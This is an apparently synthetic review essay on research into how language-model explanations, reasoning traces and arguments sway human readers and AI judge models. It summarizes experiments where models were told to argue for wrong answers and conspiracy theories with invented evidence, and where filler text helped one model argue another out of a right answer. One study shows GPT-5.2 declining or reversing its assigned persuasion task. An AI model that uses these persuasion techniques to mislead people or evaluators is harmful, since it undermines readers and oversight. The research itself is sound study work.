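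Everyone who had the system's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the answer. For the LSAT questions, it was an argument of a sentence or two. One of the researchers adapted the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote similar ones for wrong answers.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the system's answer did better when the system was right and worse when it was wrong, as they would if explanations made them agree with it more often.

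On book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on these reviews without help, and they learned after each review whether they had judged it correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the system make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less. An explanation may do less harm when readers can judge the answer for themselves, which they often can't do when they ask about a fact they don't know.

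### Explanations from language models

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 factual claims each as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. Half the claims were false. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a short explanation by ChatGPT, both, or a pair of ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT worked from the same passages, and its single explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

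Each claim is either true or false, so anyone who misjudges a claim that ChatGPT also misjudged has reached the same verdict. The study's accuracy figures can therefore be converted into acceptance rates. For groups that never saw ChatGPT's verdict, the rates show how often people reached it anyway.

| What people saw | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was right | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was wrong | Discrimination |
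|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |

ChatGPT's explanations raised agreement with its verdicts by 26 points when they were right and by 14 when they were wrong. They persuaded people in both cases, but they also helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Overall, people who read the explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, about the same as people who read the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim. They would have been right slightly more often, 78% of the time, if they had accepted every verdict.

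Readers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. Readers could notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

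Si and colleagues didn't show anyone the verdict without an explanation, so some of the effect may come from simply being told an answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues included this comparison in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They showed 320 people a few facts about a student or an adult, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student had passed a course or the adult earned more than a certain amount. A quarter saw no explanation, and the rest saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

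People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The explanations had little to add in this task, since participants could already see the facts behind each prediction.

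*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on ordinary questions, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which also used ordinary questions, compared models' confidence in their answers with that of people who read the answers and explanations. People's calibration error was much larger, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident without any gain in accuracy.

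### Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

Si and colleagues, like Marusich and colleagues, prompted the model for its verdict and then for an explanation, so their results may not apply to reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

Palod and colleagues divided 125 people into five groups of 25. Each person judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight exam problems, half of which it had got wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four each saw the answers plus either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a post-hoc explanation by DeepSeek-V3 arguing that the answer was right, or V3's arguments for and against the answer.

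| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

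The paper's abstract calls traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is stronger than these figures support. People who saw the full trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often and wrong answers almost exactly as often. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides did. Post-hoc explanations fit the description somewhat better because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points.

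Palod and colleagues also state that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They attribute that to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but this can't explain the difference between the groups because they assigned participants at random.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, and for a rate near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is:

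1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 14 percentage points

The trace's true effect on acceptance of wrong answers could therefore be anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 14. Comparing discrimination between two groups involves four acceptance rates, so the margin of error is about 19 points, larger than any gap in the table. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and some people are more trusting than others. Acceptance of right answers rose with both the trace and the post-hoc explanation, but only by roughly the margin of error. The experiment is too small to show whether reasoning traces help readers catch wrong answers or mislead them.

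The study suggests how a trace might help people who can't solve the problem themselves. After each problem, participants rated whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the trace helpful 56.5% of the time and the post-hoc explanation 83.0% of the time, even though a different model had written the explanation. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't.

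The paper's figures imply that answers were wrong about 56% of the time when people found the trace unhelpful and 45% when they found it helpful, so an unhelpful trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer. For summaries and post-hoc explanations, the figures were about 53% and 48–49%, so tidier text may weaken that sign. These gaps, too, are well within the margin of error, but if the pattern is real, it matters because the major vendors mostly show summaries.

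Before seeing the AI's answer, participants also rated how familiar they were with each problem. When they said they couldn't solve it, they correctly judged 46.7% of answers with the answer alone, 58.9% with the trace, 57.0% with the summary and 51.2% with the post-hoc explanation. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they did best with the answer alone (80.0%) and scored 63.6% with the trace. Few judgements fell into this last category, so the difference may be due to chance.

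### Arguments on both sides

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the case against an answer as well as the case for it, in both experiments that tried this. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when they saw both sides and 58.0% when they saw only the supporting explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with 44% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts when they saw both sides and 65% when they saw only the supporting side.

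Showing people arguments for both sides works well when the bad argument is visibly bad. For example, ChatGPT had to argue against the true claim that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It noted that Neptune has 14 known moons and treated this as a contradiction. Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue the side it was given, and both arguments supported the same verdict. People mentioned this agreement in 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgements, and the relative strength of the two arguments in 42%.

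But a model can also invent a fact that makes the argument for a false claim sound just as convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when it argued for the claim and correctly put him fifth when it argued against it, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader who doesn't follow baseball has no way to choose between the two arguments.

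Two-sided arguments also make people doubt right answers. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, agreement with ChatGPT's right verdicts was 87% with one explanation and only 73% with two. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If its accuracy is *A* and readers' behavior stays the same, the share of claims that they judge correctly is:

one explanation: 0.87*A* + 0.35(1 − *A*)

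both sides: 0.73*A* + 0.56(1 − *A*)

The two are equal when *A* is 60%. The same calculation for the post-hoc explanations and two-sided arguments in the experiment by Palod and colleagues gives 64%. Above that accuracy, readers lose more by doubting right answers than they gain by catching wrong ones. Two-sided arguments therefore make most sense for hard questions, or where believing something false does much more harm than rejecting something true. Readers' behavior may change with the model's accuracy, though, since people who know that a model is usually right would probably give more weight to the side it prefers.

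Bansal and colleagues had already tried a compromise in which the system explained only its preferred answer when it was confident, and also explained its second choice when it wasn't. People agreed with the system less often when it was unsure, as intended, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall.

### Which flaws readers notice

The acceptance rates don't show whether people read the reasoning critically. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this by planting errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one image, a short description of it, and the model's reasoning about whether the behavior shown was morally acceptable. Some participants saw sound reasoning. For others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or made up a detail. They asked the participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

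| Chain of thought | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers missed about 60% of the omissions, though some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of chains. People who missed an error agreed with the model and trusted it about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

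The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "definitely" and "obvious" in some versions and "might" and "perhaps" in others. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of the confident versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. These averages are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so they seem to include sound reasoning too. A confident tone may therefore make people less likely to report an error, whether or not the reasoning contains one. It had no clear effect on how much participants said they trusted the model.

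These figures are for moral judgements, and they could be higher or lower for factual claims. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, and people may excuse poor reasoning that supports what they already think. But participants could look at the image to see whether a detail was made up. People who ask about an unfamiliar fact can't check the reasoning this way, so 66% is probably too optimistic for them. Participants also knew to look for errors, because the researchers asked about them.

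Finding a false step helps only if the reader can tell whether the answer depends on it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a similar skill using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on easy school maths problems. They deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as influential. They asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four options, in 50 questions.

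The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and taking longer didn't help. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, it was the right one only 40% of the time.

In one trace about a runner called James, the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting an earlier sentence that gave this distance made no difference, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The original question also gives the distance, so the model could still get it from there after the deletion. The test finds sentences whose removal changes what comes next, so it may miss sentences that the model used but didn't need. A reader could therefore reasonably have picked the sentence about the distance.

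Scores also differed by model, with people scoring 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that people were drawn to sentences that looked important but weren't. Levy and colleagues didn't test whether this leads people to accept wrong answers. But the results make it doubtful that people can judge whether to believe an answer by reading the trace to see how the model reached it.

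### When readers can look things up

Most of these experiments gave people only the model's text to judge from. An exception was Si and colleagues' experiment, where people who read the Wikipedia passages had the best discrimination of any group. Adding ChatGPT's explanation to the passages didn't significantly change people's accuracy, though they agreed with its wrong verdicts somewhat more often (57% against 46%). *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are useful to the extent that they help people verify an answer.

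Readers still have to use the sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that included links with each answer. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

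People varied widely in how much they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who generally trusted chatbots more checked less, but whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on how much people checked. The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited, so its links can't have influenced their decisions much.

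Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy, but consulting another AI tool did. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results are misleading, so ordinary searching is probably more useful than this result suggests. They also gave half of the participants a chatbot with a warm style, which added emojis and enthusiasm but no evidence. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, but had no significant effect on whether participants agreed with right answers.

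In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations rather than laboratory experiments, along with the user's next message. They used a language model to sort the users' messages. Of those that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer, though some may have checked elsewhere.

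This scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations, much as checking was concentrated among certain people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

Users were more likely to dispute an answer when the record of the conversation included a reasoning trace. The ratio of disputes to acceptances was 28% higher for these answers after Biswas and Lin controlled for topic, model, answer length and several other factors. If a visible trace simply made people more accepting, one would expect the ratio to be lower. But models may reason more about hard questions, where they make more mistakes for users to dispute. The researchers didn't know which answers were right, so they couldn't measure how well users told right answers from wrong ones.

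Users often had little to check. About 31.9% of the answers mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that a third of the apparent appeals to authority were misidentified. Excluding that third leaves about 16 answers that appealed to authority for every one that contained a web address. Some users may have seen sources that the saved conversations didn't preserve.

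## Are arguments for false claims as persuasive as arguments for true ones?

A model's ordinary answers are a poor way to compare arguments for true and false claims, because models make most of their errors on hard questions, which readers also struggle to judge. Researchers therefore often tell a model which side to argue.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews research on persuasion by language models and gives reasons to expect either answer. A true account is consistent with itself and with what people observe, while someone defending a false claim may have to hide or explain away contradictions. People may also be good at spotting such contradictions, since one theory holds that human reasoning evolved to scrutinize claims that might be misleading.

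On the other hand, someone arguing for a false claim has more freedom, because they can start from a false premise, take an invalid step, or pick whatever sounds most plausible or satisfying. Jones and Bergen suggest that a thorough enough search could find "supernormal arguments", which would appeal to people's sense of what is plausible much as sugar appeals to an appetite that evolved for fruit.

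One proposed test is whether a model can persuade people both to believe and to disbelieve the same claim. Success is taken to show that the model's persuasiveness does not depend on whether the claim is true. This goes a little too far, because a model might move people both ways but move them further toward the truth, so the sizes of the two effects also matter.

### Everyday questions

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told models to write explanations that would convince an audience that a wrong answer was "definitely correct". The study used 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense, with wrong answers chosen to be only slightly worse than the right ones. People rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating by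 0.57, from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's raised it by 0.06 and GPT-3.5's by 0.10.

The difference between the models may not mean much. Before anyone had read an explanation, ratings of apparently the same answers ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a spread larger than any of the effects.

The explanations contained few obvious falsehoods. Raters gave GPT-4's explanations an average of 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. Ajwani and colleagues had a newer version of GPT-4 label the persuasive techniques in these explanations, and it labeled 79% as using selective evidence and only 5% as appealing to authority. But some of the "wrong" answers were barely false. For example, the model had to argue that "trouble" is something the government sometimes has too much of.

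Ajwani and colleagues didn't test arguments for right answers, but Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) did in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They used 100 commonsense questions, half of them about social situations, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They then collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without any argument come from an earlier study.

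| Argument shown | Right answers, social | Wrong answers, social | Right answers, general | Wrong answers, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Readers found wrong answers more plausible after seeing arguments for them, but found right answers less plausible after seeing arguments for those. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a model argues that something obvious is "plausible", readers may infer that it is only plausible. Ratings for right answers also started near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

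Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. The gap fell from 1.76 points with no argument to at most 1.03 with one on the social questions, and from 1.94 to at most 1.46 on the general questions. Some of this narrowing could reflect differences between the raters in the two studies. But surprisingly, arguments didn't help at all on questions where nearly everyone has the relevant knowledge.

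However, these questions measure plausibility more than truth. One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and its argument against was that many people share one. Both arguments are reasonable, and a reader who lowers their rating of the answer after reading the second hasn't come to believe anything false.

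### Headlines and exam questions

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used news headlines that were either true or false. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because" for each headline. They called an explanation deceptive if it supported the wrong verdict. The 589 participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise their rating.

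A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanations made wrong verdicts more persuasive, though most of the effect came from the verdict.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing people's ratings by 0.29 points more for false headlines and 0.40 more for true ones. This comparison is less convincing. If someone correctly rates a true headline 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, an honest explanation can raise that rating by at most 1 point, but a deceptive one can lower it by up to 3. If people's first ratings lean toward the truth, deceptive explanations will tend to change them more even if the arguments are no better.

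Participants did notice some bad arguments. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is. Invalid deceptive explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid deceptive ones did. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Readers need to know the subject to catch an invented fact, but not to catch an invalid step such as a contradiction.

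In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 participants 40 answers to exam questions from MMLU, with short explanations by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

| | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
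| Rating based on own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Maths and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

People relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Across all their judgements, though, they trusted right answers about 0.37 points more, largely because they sometimes knew enough to recognize an error.

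Prior knowledge seems to have protected them, though less than the comparison suggests. People who recognize an error tend to credit their own knowledge, so some people are in that row because they had already spotted it. Danry and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations. But participants gave those ratings after seeing the AI's feedback, and a confident explanation may have made them feel better informed.

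Fan and colleagues attribute the differences between subjects to whether a field is driven by facts, as medicine is, or depends more on logic or interpretation. The politics and history category doesn't fit this explanation well, since many of its questions are presumably about facts. The differences may simply arise because more people know some history than know any medicine. On hard questions in general, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points.

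The most persuasive explanations for wrong answers generally had a neutral tone and cited sources or statistics. Flattery and expressions of empathy worked less well. Participants saw an explanation with every answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much trust the explanations added.

### Conspiracy theories

The largest direct comparison of arguments for and against the same claims is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

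In most of the experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. The table shows the average change in belief and, for cases where the model argued for the theory, the share of its supporting claims that were false.

| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
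| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Neither arguing for nor arguing against was consistently more persuasive. With both versions of GPT-4o, the difference was well within the margin of error. In one conversation, a participant's confidence that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

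People even rated the case for a conspiracy as slightly stronger than the case against it. In the first experiment, they gave it 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the case against, and said it contained more information that was new to them. The model made more false claims when it argued for the theories, but these didn't clearly make it more persuasive. Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini and changed people's beliefs more, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

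Arguing for the truth had a larger effect on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Arguing against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media, possibly because people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe.

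After one chatbot had argued for a theory, a second corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, participants' belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers also told participants within minutes that the AI had probably misled them, a warning that people don't get when an ordinary chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

Costello and colleagues chose theories that people were unsure about, which excluded anyone with firm knowledge or a firm opinion. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes much of what might give arguments for true claims an advantage. The results apply best to claims that readers know little about, such as most obscure factual claims.

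### Allowing only true statements

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief by an average of 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against one, belief still fell by 11.0 points. Arguments against conspiracies were now clearly more persuasive than arguments for them, but because the model was restricted, not because readers had become better at judging what they read.

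The model also complied less often. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't really try, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model was still 64% as persuasive as when it was allowed to make false claims.

Carefully chosen true statements can mislead. Jones and Bergen give the example of a person who arrives late and says, "There was an accident on the freeway!" The accident may well have happened, even if it didn't cause the delay. A model can likewise list suspicious details about an event and omit the ordinary explanation. A reader who checks each statement will find nothing wrong, so checking an argument's facts isn't enough to establish its conclusion.

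OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had the same restriction, although its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy, it argued against the conspiracy 62.5% of the time and refused 15.6% of the time. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.0 points on average. The other leading models in the experiment mostly did as they were told, so this behavior depends on how a developer trains a model.

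### More claims, less accuracy

Arguments seem to be much more persuasive when they appear to contain more evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 people in the UK on political issues. Giving lots of facts and evidence worked better than the other strategies they tested, which included telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 when they just told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

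Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that increased persuasiveness reduced accuracy.

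Political opinions aren't simply true or false, so this study doesn't show whether arguments for true claims are more persuasive. It does suggest that people respond to the quantity of evidence without reliably noticing when its quality drops. A long chain of thought full of specific names and dates could persuade people in the same way, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test one.

### Models told to mislead and models that are mistaken

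In all these experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue. But when a chatbot gives someone a false answer, it has usually made a mistake and then explained it. Jones and Bergen distinguish strategic deception, which depends on a model's instructions or rewards, from incidental falsehoods such as hallucinations.

Whether a model was assigned a wrong answer or reached it by mistake may not matter much to the reader, who sees only the text. An explanation for an assigned answer is written after the fact, much like the one a model writes when it settles on an answer early and then justifies it. The results of Fan and colleagues and Danry and colleagues are therefore reasonable evidence that people will struggle to spot a mistaken model's errors when they don't know the subject.

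These studies are weaker evidence of how often people will accept those errors. Ajwani and colleagues told their models not to acknowledge that other options were possible, whereas a model answering normally may express doubt. Danry and colleagues and Fan and colleagues also removed weaker explanations before showing the rest to participants. Conversations are also more persuasive than single messages. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

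Other differences could make ordinary mistakes more persuasive than assigned ones. A model told to defend an answer it would normally reject may have only strained arguments to offer, while a model that is mistaken may recall false "facts" that fit its answer perfectly. None of these studies directly compared the two kinds of mistake. Si and colleagues did test ordinary mistakes, and their readers could sometimes tell ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from its right ones, but mostly where it contradicted itself.

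Telling a model to be truthful is also less useful against mistakes. The instruction worked on GPT-4o because the model could evidently identify many of its claims as false. A model that recalls a date incorrectly can follow the same instruction and still give the wrong date.

The biggest difference is in how often the model argues for something false. Suppose that an argument moves belief by 12 points in whichever direction the model argues. A model told to mislead moves people 12 points away from the truth every time. A model that answers honestly and is right 90% of the time moves them toward the truth on average:

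0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 points

If the model is right only 40% of the time and still argues for every answer, its arguments move readers an average of 2.4 points in the wrong direction. When readers can't tell good arguments from bad ones, the effect depends on how accurate the model is and how readily it abstains. Both tend to be worst on obscure questions, where readers are also least able to judge for themselves.

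## Are AI judges swayed by reasoning?

Other models now read much of what language models write, often with no person checking. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) note that models grade other models on benchmarks, provide feedback used to train new models, and assess each other's reasoning in systems where several models work together. A persuasive error could therefore raise a benchmark score, earn a reward in training, or spread to other models before anyone notices.

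A judge model could be harder to mislead than a human reader because it has more factual knowledge. But in its training text, careful-looking reasoning usually accompanies right answers, so it may treat such reasoning as evidence that an answer is right.

### Showing a judge the reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had ten models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The answers were Qwen3-8B's responses to 500 questions from Natural Questions, and 23.2% of them were correct. The judges had to reply, without reasoning first, "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

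When Qwen3-8B itself judged the answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. The table converts the results for five judges into acceptance rates. Each cell gives the rate without the reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% |
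| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |

Tu and colleagues class the first two judges as weak. Reasoning made them accept more correct answers but added even more wrong ones, and Qwen3-8B's discrimination between the two fell from about 35 points to 10.

One question was who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns". The right answer is Lisa Stelly, but Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel. In its reasoning, the model first placed the song on *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then described Kessel as a fan with a connection to the band, wrote "Let me make sure", and confirmed the name without adding any evidence. The account was coherent, and weak judges accepted it. A judge that recognized the album error would have had reason to distrust the rest, although that error doesn't prove the name wrong.

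The strong judges became more sceptical when they saw the reasoning, but not always better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude's verdicts matched the truth 75.8% of the time without the reasoning and 84.0% with it. This gain depends on more than three-quarters of the answers being wrong, which favours a judge that rejects more. If half the answers had been right, accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates would have given about 81% without the reasoning and 74% with it. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, did fall from 51% to 31%, but Claude also rejected many right answers.

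Even this scepticism disappeared when the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. Claude accepted 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% and 87%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong, but they didn't test this. There may also be another cause, because the judges rejected DeepSeek's wrong answers surprisingly often without the reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B accepted about 34% of them, compared with 77% of Qwen3-8B's.

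Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this test were correct. Putting the same statements at the end of the reasoning lowered most judges' pass rates less. So the strong judges also respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads, and they can reject a correct answer because of it.

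### Padding that persuades

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested whether one model could argue another out of a right answer. For MMLU questions that the second model had answered correctly, the first had to assume that a particular wrong answer was true and argue for it. The second model then read the argument and answered again. The first model succeeded 21 percentage points more often on average when the second saw its thinking as well as its argument.

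To find out why, the researchers replaced the thinking with other text. They did this for one pair of small models, in which Tencent's Hunyuan-7B tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B.

| What accompanied the argument | Successful persuasion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The model's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
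| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced more than four-fifths of the gain from real thinking, and repeating the conclusion beat it. Longer padding also worked better, with a success rate of 47.0% at 20 tokens and 67.8% at 1,000. The result resembles what Gekhman and colleagues found when they replaced a model's reasoning with "Let me think.", except that their filler helped a model recall the truth, while this padding helped a model abandon it.

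The last row of the table shows that the content of the reasoning still matters. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The substitute thinking came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a stronger model that has to defend a false answer may include objections to that answer in its reasoning, though the paper doesn't check for this.

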